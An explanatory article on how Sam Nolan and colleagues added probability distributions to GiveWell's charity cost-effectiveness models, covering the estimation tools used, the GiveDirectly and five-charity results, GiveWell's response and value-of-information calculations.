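# Rebuilding GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models with probability distributions

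## GiveWell's single-number models and the tools for adding uncertainty

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that looks for charities, mostly in global health, where a donated dollar does the most good. It expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026. Its staff choose between programmes largely by cost-effectiveness analysis, using models that estimate how much good a programme does per dollar. The models are spreadsheets, and for most of GiveWell's history each cell has held a single best guess and each model has produced a single final estimate.

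In 2022 Sam Nolan rewrote one of those spreadsheets, replacing the uncertain values with probability distributions. He worked with the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that made estimation software, and started with the model of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households without conditions. He then rebuilt the models of other GiveWell top charities with Hannah Rokebrand and Tanae Rao, and the three used the results to estimate the value of further research.

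### From bed nets to multiples of cash

Most of GiveWell's models are based mainly on the burden of a problem, the effect of a programme on that burden, and the programme's cost, as GiveWell explained in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023). In its simplified model of the insecticide-treated bed nets that the Against Malaria Foundation pays for in Uganda, malaria kills 0.6% of children under five each year, and the nets work for two years and prevent 51% of those deaths. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 0.0061 deaths averted per child reached, or one for about every 163 children. Dividing by the $22 cost of reaching a child gives deaths averted per dollar. Further rows add 15% for deaths averted among older people and 71% for the higher incomes that protected children earn as adults, then subtract 33% for the chance that GiveWell's money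 displaces another funder's.

To add up deaths averted and income gained, GiveWell has to judge how much each is worth. It expresses these judgments as moral weights, numbers that convert each kind of benefit into a common unit. The unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption, or spending power, for one year. In the GiveDirectly model that Nolan worked from, a recipient starts at $285.92 a year, so a year at $571.84 counts as one unit. The models value other changes by taking the base-2 logarithm of new consumption divided by old, so a 50% increase is worth 0.58 units and a quadrupling is worth 2. An extra $100 is therefore worth nearly nine times as much to this recipient as to someone ten times richer.

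*Givewell models in explained maths*, a page from a volunteer project on such models, writes the GiveDirectly spreadsheet as an equation. A household of *h* people receives a transfer *s* and invests a share *i* of it. The rest raises each member's consumption in the first year from the baseline *b* to *b* + (1 − *i*)*s*/*h*, and the model takes the logarithm of that increase. The investment brings smaller gains in later years, which the model discounts to present value before dividing by the transfer's cost.

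GiveWell then compared every other programme with this one. By "10x cash", it meant ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's transfers. Cash is a good benchmark because few people doubt that money helps the very poor, and because its model is GiveWell's simplest. In 2022 GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation was 7.1 to 15.4 times as cost-effective as cash, depending on where it worked. That range shows how GiveWell's best guess varied by location and doesn't include the uncertainty in each guess.

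GiveWell's benchmark is no longer tied to GiveDirectly. GiveWell (2024) re-evaluated the charity's main programme and estimated its value at 2.6 to 3.8 times the old benchmark, with much of the rise coming from benefits to people who receive no transfer. Since November 2025 the benchmark has been the cost of doubling consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day, in 2017 dollars adjusted for local prices. GiveWell (2026) puts this at about 0.003 units of value per dollar, roughly the same as the old benchmark, so older multiples remain comparable. But "1x cash" in Nolan's 2022 models means GiveWell's estimate for GiveDirectly at the time, and GiveWell now rates that programme at three to four times its benchmark.

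### What a single number leaves out

The 18x that GiveWell reports for nets in Uganda is a point estimate, a single best guess for an uncertain quantity. GiveWell calls such estimates "extremely rough" and also considers other evidence, such as an organisation's track record. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a webinar about a grant that turned out roughly twice as cost-effective as expected, the researcher Alex Cohen called the estimates behind grant decisions "pretty noisy". A reader of the spreadsheet cannot tell how uncertain each estimate is, or which of two programmes has the less certain one.

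A probability distribution describes how likely each possible value of a quantity is. For example, a cost might be most likely to be near $20 but have some chance of being $40.

Using distributions can also change the best guess itself. Suppose a funder has $600 for bed nets, and a net will cost either $2 or $6 with equal probability. A spreadsheet that uses the average cost of $4 returns 150 nets. But the funder will get either 300 or 100 nets, which is 200 on average, so the spreadsheet's answer is a quarter too low even though it used the correct average cost.

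The division causes the error. Replacing inputs with their means gives the correct average when a model adds inputs or multiplies independent ones, which covers a good part of a GiveWell model. It generally gives the wrong average when the model divides by an uncertain cost. The same is true when the model takes the logarithm of an uncertain level of consumption, which GiveWell's unit of value requires. That error can run in the opposite direction, because the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms.

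A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value at random from each input's distribution, runs the model, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The recorded results form a distribution, and their mean is the expected result. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% leaves the 95% interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its input distributions are right. The interval will be too narrow if the modeller set the input ranges too narrowly or left out something important.

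Choosing the programme with the highest point estimate creates a further problem, because that estimate tends to be too high. This is known as the optimizer's curse. If twenty programmes are equally good and each estimate contains some random error, the programme at the top of the list will be the one with the largest error in its favour, and a funder who picks it will be disappointed. Choosing this way also favours programmes with weak evidence, because their errors are larger. The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a view of what is plausible formed from other information. This moves the noisiest estimates furthest towards the prior. GiveWell holds that its staff mostly do this already when they discount weak studies by hand. Distributions help insofar as they show which estimates are noisy, but they do not correct the bias on their own, since a distribution centred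 on an overestimate is still centred too high.

### Squiggle and its forerunners

Cole Haus added distributions to these models before Nolan did. Haus's *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis for GiveWell cost-effectiveness analysis* rebuilt them in Python using PyMC3, a library for probabilistic models, and SALib, which measures how strongly each input affects the result. By early 2022, GiveWell had not incorporated that work into its research.

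Before working on uncertainty, Nolan built a tool to check units. *Pedant, a type checker for Cost Effectiveness Analysis* (Nolan, 2022) presented a small language that tracks the units of every quantity and reports an error when a calculation combines units that do not match. When he entered the GiveDirectly model, Pedant reported that it added dollars per person to dollars per person per year. The spreadsheet relied on an unstated assumption that recipients spend the first part of the money over exactly one year. He found a second unstated assumption about the year in which investments pay back. Neither was a large mistake, but readers could not question assumptions that the spreadsheet did not show. Nolan planned to add uncertainty to Pedant next, but he later wrote in comments on the Pedant post that he was no longer as interested in checking units, and he did his work on uncertainty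 in Squiggle instead.

Squiggle is QURI's language for estimation, and Nolan was one of its developers. Squiggle's *Overview* presents it as a minimalist language for intuitive estimates, as opposed to statistical analysis of data. One line shows most of the idea:

`transfer_efficiency = 0.75 to 0.9`

In Squiggle, the share of a donation that reaches recipients can be written as "0.75 to 0.9". Putting "to" between two positive numbers creates a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval between them, so the share has a 5% chance of being below 0.75 and a 5% chance of being above 0.9. (Nolan reports his results as 95% intervals, which are wider.) A lognormal quantity has a logarithm that follows a bell curve. It is never negative, and its distribution has a longer tail on the high side. The median here is 0.82, the square root of 0.75 × 0.9.

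A share cannot exceed 1, but the distribution this shorthand produces gives about a two in ten thousand chance that it will. That hardly matters at these values, but it would for a share close to 1. Squiggle offers other distributions for such cases. For the share of a transfer that households invest, Nolan used `beta(32, 50)`, which stays between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 39%.

Nolan's model uses named variables instead of a spreadsheet's cell references, so a reader sees formulas such as `total_adjustment_factor * value_per_dollar_after_charity_adjustments`. He published the model as an online notebook, with explanation and links between the lines of code. A checkbox can switch an assumption on or off, and anyone can copy the model and propose a change to the original.

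To see how much labour the notation saves, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Nolan announced the model, rewrote the transfer-efficiency line in Python. The code loads three libraries, takes the logarithms of 0.75 and 0.9, looks up where the 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution fall, solves for the mean and spread that fit, draws 10,000 samples and plots the curve. The plotting function defines the lognormal in an unusual way, which added five minutes to the commenter's work. The code also sets up a seeded random-number generator but never uses it, a mistake that is harder to make in a single line. Another commenter replied that most of the trouble lies in converting percentiles, and that Python also needs only one line if a spreadsheet does the conversion. He also asked what happens when an estimator has the 10th and 90th percentiles in mind, which "to" does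 not accept.

### Guesstimate and Causal

Two tools already let people calculate with ranges without writing code. Ozzie Gooen, who later founded QURI, launched *Guesstimate* as a free, open-source web app for models whose cells hold distributions. At the time, the alternatives were mostly expensive Excel add-ons and statistical packages that take a long time to learn. Nolan regarded Squiggle as Guesstimate's successor.

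Causal is a commercial product from a London company of the same name, and its customers are mainly finance teams. In the Muse podcast episode *Thinking in probabilities*, co-founder Taimur Abdaal argued for it on the grounds that ranges are an intuitive way to estimate and spreadsheets handle them poorly. *Causal Scenarios for Google Sheets* (Abdaal, 2020) offered an add-on for people who wanted to keep using spreadsheets. The user gives a range for each assumption, and the add-on runs hundreds of simulations.

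Causal played a small part in the GiveWell work. Nolan published his GiveDirectly model in Squiggle and said he could have obtained all of its results with Causal or Guesstimate. The volunteer project that wrote out the GiveDirectly equation links to a Causal version beside it. David Reinstein, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, started that project in his own time and described it as a joint effort with Nolan and others. The project's page on the equation doesn't list who built the Causal version. Nolan had called Causal "amazing" a few months earlier and hoped it would save him development time, so he may have helped build it, but there is no evidence that he did.

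Two of the three tools are now only being maintained, and the third has been sold. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (Gooen, 2026) announced in June that QURI would stop developing software and doing research. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, the site that hosts Squiggle models, will keep running with security updates but no major changes. QURI has no full-time staff left, and Gooen expects committed funding to cover basic upkeep for at least four years. The software company Lucanet bought Causal in October 2024 and promised to continue the service for its 300 or more finance customers (*Causal, key player in the financial planning and analysis (FP&A) market*). Lucanet has since launched a planning product that builds on Causal, according to FF News' *Lucanet xP&A empowers CFOs to Create Value Beyond the Financial Function*. It is unclear whether the original app still opens models from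 2022.

### Did the work need a new language?

Several readers questioned the need for Squiggle. A researcher at the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effect on wellbeing, described routinely moving figures from Google Sheets into the statistical language R and back. He asked why anyone should adopt a language that would need support for as long as people used it. A commenter on QURI's announcement, *Squiggle early access*, had enjoyed hours with Squiggle but asked who needed a tool between Guesstimate, which handles simple models, and established tools such as Stan and PyMC3, which handle complicated ones.

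Nolan thought Squiggle was for people who want to calculate with uncertainty but do not want to learn a probabilistic programming language. He had tried the GiveDirectly model in Stan and found the result "very far from glamorous", though he admitted he was no expert in Stan. He expected Squiggle's advantage to come from its functions, which let a modeller write a calculation once and reuse it, but he conceded that the GiveDirectly model did not use that advantage. He also conceded that software does not help with the hard parts of such a model, which are working out how a programme leads to benefits and estimating the inputs, and that GiveWell had already done both.

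Nolan says the choice of tool did not affect the findings, so the doubters were right on that narrow question. The worry about long-term support also looks better founded after QURI's announcement. Squiggle's main advantage was that a reader could follow the model line by line, but that matters less than it did in 2022. Gooen is unsure that Squiggle could support a large company now, partly because language models have changed the trade-offs around decision tools. Any language model can also quickly write the Python that one commenter found a chore.

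In 2023 GiveWell decided to keep its models in spreadsheets rather than move them to Squiggle or Python, even where it planned to add simple Monte Carlo runs. Its staff had told Nolan that Pedant was too technical for newcomers. GiveWell reasoned that anyone can see the assumptions in a spreadsheet, including donors, health experts and staff who do not program. Outsiders who want a different format therefore have to translate each model themselves and repeat the job when GiveWell revises it. Max Ghenis translated the November 2025 spreadsheets into an open-source web version, which he describes in *Interactive replication of GiveWell's cost effectiveness* as a side project of narrow scope.

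## What the rebuilt models showed

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2022), Nolan found that doubling one person's consumption for a year through GiveDirectly costs $468.93 on average. His 95% interval ran from $130.56 to $1,185.44, a ninefold spread that he considered small for a charity estimate. The analysis took about 40 hours. He kept GiveWell's structure and nearly all of its central values, so his main contribution was judging how far off each value might be.

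### The GiveDirectly model, input by input

The model starts with the share of a donation that reaches households. GiveDirectly's spending records give a past average, but Nolan wanted a figure for future donations and used a guess of 75% to 90% from the forecaster Nuño Sempere.

The model then divides a $1,000 transfer equally among the members of a household, so the amount per person depends on household size. Nolan had records of individual households, so he could make a Bayesian update, which revises a prior distribution as data come in. He gave the average household size a gamma distribution and treated each household's size as a Poisson count. With these choices, the update only requires adding the number of people counted to one of the gamma distribution's parameters and the number of households to the other. The uncertainty shrinks quickly with more data. If 500 households averaged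 4.7 people, for example, the 95% interval for the average would be about 4.5 to 4.9.

Nolan also used a Bayesian update to estimate baseline consumption at $285.92 per person a year, or 78 cents a day. He had a survey average instead of individual records, so he entered that average once for every household in the sample. This accounts for sampling error, but the survey may also not represent the people GiveDirectly now pays. Nolan first allowed for recipients being better off than the survey suggested, because GiveDirectly had stopped selecting poorer households and begun paying whole villages. He agreed to drop this allowance after a commenter pointed out that GiveWell had already checked and found consumption of 79 cents a day in such villages.

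The Happier Lives Institute thinks the baseline is too low. Its *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (2025) says that GiveWell relied on a single study, and that a larger set of data shows recipients are 70% richer than GiveWell assumed. Raising the baseline that much would cut the first-year benefit in Nolan's model by more than a third.

Sempere modeled the share of the transfer that households invest as `beta(32, 50)`, choosing the spread by eye. This distribution has a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 50%. It describes uncertainty about the average share, and individual households would vary far more.

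Recipients spend the other 61%, about $130 each. Over one year, that raises consumption by 45%, which is worth 0.54 units. The one-year period was one of the unstated assumptions Nolan had found in *Type Checking GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost Effective Analysis*, his earlier study of the spreadsheet's units. In one version of the new model, he let the period range from six months to three years. The benefit is 0.47 units at the short end and 0.61 at the long end, so the assumption made little difference to the result.

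The invested money brings smaller gains for a decade. In GiveWell's old model, consumption was about 5% above baseline from the second year to the ninth and about 8% above it in the tenth, the year GiveWell assumed recipients would sell what they had bought. GiveWell discounted later gains at 4% a year. Nolan replaced the yearly payments with a continuous stream because a repaired roof helps all year round. This raised the value of the investment by about 2%.

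Adjustments for changes in prices, child development, illness and child mortality complete the model. Nolan multiplied these together where GiveWell had added the percentages.

To find out which inputs affect the result most, Nolan's code calculates the correlation between each input and the result across the simulated runs, then squares it. If the inputs are independent and the result changes roughly linearly with each, the squared correlation is the share of the variance in the result that comes from that input. The test can miss an input whose effect reverses partway through its range.

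Nolan suspected that the guessed inputs contributed far more uncertainty than the ones with Bayesian updates, but he had not measured this when he announced the model. Some guesses contribute little. For example, the share of a donation that reaches households multiplies everything else in the model, but a range of 75% to 90% accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the logarithm of the final cost.

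### Average cost and average benefit

Nolan's headline figure of $469 per doubling is an average cost, which can mislead a donor with a fixed budget. A lognormal distribution with the same 95% interval has a median of $393 and a log standard deviation *σ* of 0.563. Its mean is the median times e^(*σ*²/2), or about $461, which is close to Nolan's figure.

A donor with a fixed budget needs to know the average number of doublings per dollar. Under the same distribution, that average is 0.00298, which implies a cost of about $336 per doubling. This cost is the median *divided* by e^(*σ*²/2). As in the bed-net example, the gap comes from dividing by an uncertain cost.

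GiveWell's old benchmark for cash was about 0.00334 units per dollar, or $299 per unit. On the donor's measure, the two models are only 12% apart. The $469 figure is over 50% higher than $299 mostly because of the choice of average, rather than because adding uncertainty raised the cost of helping.

### The elasticity of 1.59

While transcribing the spreadsheet, Nolan noticed that GiveWell valued money in two incompatible ways. It modeled benefits with logarithms, which make every doubling of consumption equally valuable, but it based its discount rate on the assumption that a doubling is worth less to someone who is already richer.

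Economists describe this with the elasticity of marginal utility, *η*. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more dollar falls by about *η* percent. If *η* is 1, utility is logarithmic. Otherwise utility is proportional to *c*^(1 − *η*)/(1 − *η*), where *c* is consumption, and doubling consumption from *c* adds

*c*^(1 − *η*) × (2^(1 − *η*) − 1)/(1 − *η*).

A second doubling of consumption starts from 2*c*, so it adds 2^(1 − *η*) times as much utility as the first. GiveWell used an *η* of 1.59 in its discount rate, which makes this factor 2^(−0.59), or about 0.66. If the first doubling is worth 1 unit, the two together are worth about 1.66 units, compared with 2 in the logarithmic model.

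GiveDirectly benefits from this correction because its transfers raise consumption by less than a full doubling. With an *η* of 1.59, a 45% increase is worth 0.59 units instead of 0.54. Nolan's average cost fell from about $468 to $415.87, with a 95% interval of $119.54 to $962.49. This 11% fall in cost means about 12% more benefit per dollar, though Nolan described it as an 11% gain in cost-effectiveness.

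One commenter objected that the evidence for a high *η* came from the United Kingdom, where output per person is more than twenty times Kenya's. Nolan replied that studies had found about 1.5 in the UK and 1.4 across 20 OECD countries, and conceded that he could have given *η* a distribution. Those estimates don't answer the objection, because most OECD countries are rich too. The commenter still found it plausible that a first doubling is worth more than a second. Ligon and Woolley (2022) also criticised GiveWell's use of logarithmic utility in *GiveWell's Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor*.

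GiveWell's assumptions were inconsistent whichever value is right. It expected consumption to grow by 3% a year and included roughly 1.7 percentage points in its discount rate for this reason, calculated as (1.59 − 1) × 3%. If utility were logarithmic, that component would be zero. GiveWell could therefore have kept logarithmic utility and lowered the discount rate, which would also have favoured GiveDirectly, but only by a few percent.

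### The interval after GiveWell's 2024 revision

GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) moved its estimate of GiveDirectly's cost per unit below Nolan's interval. With the old benchmark at $299 per unit, the new multiples imply costs of $115 in Kenya and $79 in Malawi, with three other countries in between. All five are below Nolan's lower limit of $130.56, and his distribution implies only about a 1.5% probability of a cost as low as Kenya's.

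GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) gives the components for Rwanda, the median country:

| Benefits counted | Units of value per $1 million | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients' own consumption | 5,736 | $174 |
| Plus gains to people who receive no transfer | 9,366 | $107 |
| Plus child deaths averted | 10,203 | $98 |
| Plus other effects | 11,021 | $91 |

The first row mostly reflects changes to inputs that Nolan had modelled. GiveWell now thinks that recipients outside Kenya are poorer than it had assumed and that their gains fade more slowly. The resulting $174 is at about the 7th percentile of Nolan's distribution, so his ranges were wide enough to cover those errors.

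Counting the gains to non-recipients moves the estimate outside the interval. When recipients spend their money locally, shopkeepers and millers earn more and spend more. A study of 10,500 households in Kenya found $2.50 of economic activity for each dollar given. GiveWell discounted that result and estimated that non-recipients gain 60% to 70% as much as recipients. According to GiveDirectly, GiveWell's old model subtracted 5% for harm to non-recipients. *Givewell models in explained maths* lists a term for this loss.

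GiveWell had considered the effect in its old model but now believes it gave it the wrong sign, a worse error than leaving the benefit out. In early 2022, a range around −5% that also included +63% would have looked absurd, even though the Kenyan results had been available as a working paper since 2019.

The 25th and 75th percentiles of GiveWell's new estimate for Rwanda are 2.0 and 4.1 times the old benchmark, or about $150 and $73 per unit. The middle half of Nolan's estimate ran from about $269 to $575. The ranges don't overlap, although the top of each is roughly double the bottom. GiveWell's best guess more than tripled and its uncertainty is proportionally about as large as Nolan's was, which is a reason to treat the new range with some caution too.

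### Five charities and some repaired distributions

In October 2022 Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao entered *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* in GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, which paid for criticism of its work. The entry received an honourable mention and $5,000. They spent about 300 hours on it and covered GiveDirectly, the Against Malaria Foundation, Malaria Consortium, New Incentives and Helen Keller International. Malaria Consortium gives children preventive malaria medicine, New Incentives pays Nigerian families to have infants vaccinated, and Helen Keller International supplies vitamin A.

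Helen Keller International had the highest average cost-effectiveness in the rebuilt models. The calculations on the value of research imply a figure of about 0.061 units of value per dollar, roughly 18 times the old benchmark for cash transfers. The other three health charities were also at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, which agreed with GiveWell's own view.

Only some of the ranges were based on published data. Rao's first model of the Against Malaria Foundation, released before the contest, used published confidence intervals for disease burden and the effect of nets, but for many other inputs Rao set an arbitrary 95% interval of 10% either side of GiveWell's value. The model covered only the Democratic Republic of Congo and left out gains in income. It gave an average of $6,980 per death averted, compared with GiveWell's $7,759. In a forum discussion in the summer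 of 2022, Nolan wrote that he had copied GiveWell's work and "pulled some numbers out of thin air" for his uncertainty ranges.

A more serious admission in the contest entry is that when a distribution showed a substantial chance of negative value or had extremely long tails, the modellers assumed they had made a mistake and "fixed" it. They called this an aesthetic bias. Some of these distributions were surely mistaken, but others may have been correct, and a modeller who changes only the ones that look wrong will end up with ranges that are too narrow. This happened mostly in the calculations of what other funders would have done without the donation.

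Sempere pointed out a related problem in Rao's model. If there is a 10% chance that someone else would have paid for the nets, multiplying the benefit by 0.9 gives the right average. But the donation has either its full effect or none, which a smooth distribution around 0.9 doesn't represent.

The New Incentives model still had very long tails despite efforts to reduce them. Rokebrand, who built it, could not tell whether they came from the many steps between paying a family and preventing a death or from an oversight.

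Nolan and colleagues also built each charity's model separately, so inputs that should be identical varied independently. For example, GiveWell valued averting the death of a child under five from malaria at 116.9 units, but in the combined simulation that value could be higher for one charity than for another in the same run. This exaggerates the differences between the charities. Nolan and colleagues acknowledged the problem and said Squiggle could handle shared inputs, but the individual models were already running slowly.

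### Do the ranges change the ranking?

Rao later described the changes in average cost-effectiveness as very slight, and Helen Keller stayed first. A funder who supports the charity with the highest average would have made the same choice.

The ranges matter more if the funder distrusts uncertain estimates. Rao's *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* corrected for the optimizer's curse by combining each charity's distribution with a normal prior that had a mean of 0.01 units per dollar and a standard deviation of 0.005. When the estimate is also normal, the adjusted value is an average of the estimate and the prior mean, each weighted by one over its variance. New Incentives fell from second to fourth because its distribution was wide.

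Rao also tested what happens when a model captures only part of the uncertainty. New Incentives stayed second when Rao cut every standard deviation to an eighth of its full size, but it fell to third at a quarter and fourth at a half or more. Rao concluded that GiveWell should put distributions on all of its inputs, because modelling only some of the uncertainty could produce a different ranking.

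The demotion depends heavily on the prior, which is centred on about three times the old cash benchmark. Helen Keller's average of 0.061 is ten standard deviations above that centre, so anyone who held this prior would have thought a charity as cost-effective as Helen Keller practically impossible. Rao warned that normal distributions were convenient but probably wrong. The demotion also depends on the New Incentives model, the least finished of the five. In a later note on the post, Rao no longer endorsed all of its arguments but left it up as a strong version of a case that now seemed not quite right.

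Noah Haber, one of the contest's winners, proposed a simpler rule in which GiveWell would run simulations and choose programmes by a low point in the distribution of each one's cost-effectiveness, such as the 20th percentile. A programme with weak evidence would then need a much higher average to compete. Haber also suggested ranking programmes by their probability of being more cost-effective than cash transfers.

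### GiveWell's reply and its current models

GiveWell rejected the lower-bound rule in December 2023, mainly because its inputs already contain discounts for weak evidence. A trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult incomes, and GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect. It accepts the evidence for preventive malaria medicine almost at face value. Using the 20th percentile on top of these discounts would penalise deworming twice for the same weak evidence. The same objection applies to Rao's adjustment, which started from estimates that GiveWell had already reduced.

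GiveWell could instead remove its discounts and make one correction to the final figure. It preferred to correct inputs because its staff have a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly raise someone's income than of how cost-effective a deworming charity should be. It also argued that no percentile can account for structural uncertainty, since a simulation covers only what the modeller included.

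The argument about double counting is convincing where GiveWell has made the discounts, but in its reply GiveWell named cases where it had not. It had averaged noisy tests within each country to estimate how much mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide weakens nets, and so cut the effect of nets by 59% in Chad but by 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It had also attributed 2% of young children's diarrhoea deaths to rotavirus in the Indian state of Bihar, against 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. GiveWell thought both contrasts implausible and planned to fix such inputs directly.

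GiveWell accepted the case for showing uncertainty. It promised 25th and 75th percentiles for the main inputs of its models, and simple Monte Carlo simulations for top charities. For example, it estimated that nets in Uganda were 18 times as good as cash, with quartiles of 7 and 27. GiveWell therefore saw a one-in-four chance that the nets were less than 7 times as good as cash. Under Haber's rule, they would count as less than 7x. If the distribution were lognormal, those quartiles would imply a 95% interval whose upper end is about 50 times its lower end. That is far wider than Nolan's ninefold interval for GiveDirectly, though he had expected the other charities' intervals to span a factor of 100 to 1,000.

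GiveWell has kept at least part of its promise. Its GiveDirectly report, updated in October 2025, gives percentiles for most of the main inputs and for the final estimate. The final range of 2.0 to 4.1 is wider than the range from varying any single input, as one would expect if GiveWell had combined the inputs in a simulation. For the top charities, the November 2025 spreadsheets still produce one final multiple for each programme and place. It is unclear whether all of these spreadsheets have accompanying simulations.

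Max Ghenis reproduced those multiples in his interactive version. His figures matched GiveWell's to within 0.001% for 46 of the 51 combinations of charity and place. He did not check the other five, which were for GiveDirectly and used a simplified model. Users can vary one input at a time but cannot give several inputs distributions at once. Doubling the moral weight of a young child's life doubles the estimates for all four charities that mainly prevent deaths and leaves the order of the charities unchanged.

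Location makes a much larger difference. Helen Keller's programme is estimated at 79 times the benchmark in Niger and 6 times in Côte d'Ivoire, while nets reach 23 times in Guinea. GiveWell can fund a charity in one country and not another, so the global averages in the 2022 models could not show whether uncertainty would change its funding choices.

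## How much further research would be worth

A funder choosing between charities can give now, or pay for research first and give what is left. Research is worth funding only if it might change the choice. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is an upper limit on the value of research, calculated by assuming that the research would reveal every charity's true cost-effectiveness.

Without research, the best a funder can do is support the charity with the highest mean. With perfect information, the funder would support whichever charity is truly best. A simulation can estimate how much better that would be. Each run draws one possible true value for every charity and records the highest, and the average of these is the informed value, *I*. The highest of the charities' means is the uninformed value, *U*. EVPI is the difference:

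EVPI = *I* − *U* = E[max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ)] − max(E[*X*₁], …, E[*X*ₙ])

Suppose charity A is certain to yield 10 units per dollar, and charity B yields either 0 or 18 with equal chance. B's mean is 9, so a funder who knows only this picks A and gets 10. A funder who learns B's true yield before choosing gets 18 half the time and 10 the other half, or 14 on average. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, 4 units per dollar. If B yielded either 0 or 9, it could never beat A, so learning its true yield would be worth nothing, even though that yield is uncertain.

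The cost ratio expresses EVPI as a share of the budget. A funder who spends *C* of a budget *M* on research gets (*M* − *C*) × *I* from the remainder, compared with *M* × *U* from giving everything away immediately. The two are equal when *C*/*M* = (*I* − *U*)/*I*, which is 4/14, or about 29%, in the example. With $100, the funder could spend $28.57 on research and give away $71.43 at 14 units per dollar, which produces 1,000 units, the same as giving all $100 to A.

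Health economists use such calculations to decide whether a treatment needs another trial. Froolow, a forum writer who models cost-effectiveness for a pharmaceutical company, cites an analysis of the heart attack drug streptokinase. According to the analysis, further evidence was worth so little that health services could have adopted the drug five years earlier, without several large trials.

### One part in 7 trillion

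In August 2022, Nolan calculated the value of learning GiveDirectly's true cost-effectiveness before choosing between it and GiveWell's other charities. He found that the research would be worth funding only if the donations being allocated were at least 7 trillion times the cost of the research. In his model, GiveDirectly is almost never more cost-effective than the other charities, so a more exact estimate for it would almost never change where donations go.

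A commenter objected that this number reflects confidence inside an argument but leaves out doubt about the argument itself. The objection is right. A lognormal distribution with the 95% interval later published for GiveDirectly gives the charity about a 6 in a trillion chance of matching the Against Malaria Foundation's mean, which is more certainty than any spreadsheet can justify. If the model instead has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and GiveDirectly would then have a 5% chance of being 20% better than the alternative, the research would be worth about 0.01% of the budget. For a $100 million decision that is $10,000, which is small but still 700 million times Nolan's figure.

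GiveWell's 2024 revision shows how easily such tiny probabilities can change. Multiplying GiveDirectly's distribution by 3.5, and changing nothing else, raises the probability from 6 in a trillion to about 1 in 2,000.

Nolan's practical conclusion is better supported than his number. In Froolow's simulation, which used roughly guessed distributions, every charity except GiveDirectly had some chance of being the best. Nolan also wrote that his GiveDirectly estimate provided "extremely little" information and that ranges for GiveWell's top charities would not influence real decisions. He built the model mainly as a proof of concept for fields with much larger uncertainties.

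### Where the 11.3% comes from

For the contest entry, Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao ran the calculation on all five charities together and found an expected value of perfect information (EVPI) of 0.00774 units of value per dollar. Perfect information would therefore raise the expected value of a donated dollar from 0.0611, the mean for Helen Keller International, to about 0.069. The cost ratio is 11.3%, and they took this as the largest share of its budget that GiveWell should spend on researching these charities.

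They also calculated a ratio for each charity alone, by treating that charity as uncertain and fixing the other four at their means:

| Charity | Mean units per dollar | 95% interval | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | 0.0611 | 0.0465–0.0819 | 0.75% |
| New Incentives | 0.0521 | 0.0139–0.117 | 10.3% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 0.0384 | 0.0234–0.0616 | 0.4% |
| Malaria Consortium | 0.0318 | 0.0196–0.0452 | 0% |
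| GiveDirectly | 0.00359 | 0.00167–0.00682 | 0% |

Nearly all the value of further research comes from New Incentives, whose mean is close to Helen Keller's and whose interval is by far the widest. The unexplained long tails in its model matter less than the width of the interval. A plain lognormal with the same interval still gives New Incentives about a one in five chance of beating Helen Keller's mean, and a cost ratio of about 8.5%. But if the interval is too wide, most of the 11.3% disappears.

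No real study provides perfect information, so Nolan and colleagues advised spending about a tenth of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), or 1.13% of the budget. They took this rule from the consultant Douglas Hubbard. A reader asked what justified it, but no reply appears on the page. In an MIT lecture, Richard de Neufville gives a looser rule, that a test costing more than half of EVPI is not worthwhile, but admits that he cannot document it.

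The example of charities A and B shows why no fixed fraction of EVPI can be right for every study. If a study of B gives the correct answer 80% of the time, good news raises B's expected value to 14.4, and the study is worth 2.2 units, or 55% of EVPI. A study that is correct 60% of the time is worth 0.4 units, or 10% of EVPI. A study that is correct 55% of the time is worth nothing, because good news would raise B's expected value only to 9.9 and the funder would still choose A.

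The same reader also suggested that "budget" should mean all the spending the research could influence. At $500 million a year for ten years, 1% would be $50 million, or about $5 million of research a year. This still assumes that GiveWell would give everything to a single charity, which it doesn't.

### The fistula charity

Research can also reveal charities a funder has not considered. Rokebrand spent three days on a rough model of the Catherine Hamlin Fistula Foundation, which treats and works to prevent obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that leaves women incontinent. GiveWell had looked at a different charity with a similar name, the Fistula Foundation.

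Rokebrand's model gave a mean of 0.057 units per dollar, slightly below Helen Keller's, so a funder relying on means would not choose the charity. But its distribution was wide, and comparing it with Helen Keller's value fixed at its mean gave a cost ratio of 17%. Perfect information about this charity alone was worth more than perfect information about all five top charities together.

The 17% applies only to money that the foundation could use. If it could use $10 million, further research would be worth at most roughly $2 million, however large GiveWell's total budget is.

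To find out what to study, Nolan and colleagues calculated the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), the gain from learning a single input. For an input *Y*, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Draw a possible true value of *Y*.
2. Average the charity's cost-effectiveness over all the other inputs, given that value.
3. Record this average or Helen Keller's mean, whichever is higher.
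4. Repeat for many values of *Y*, average the recorded figures, and subtract the uninformed value.

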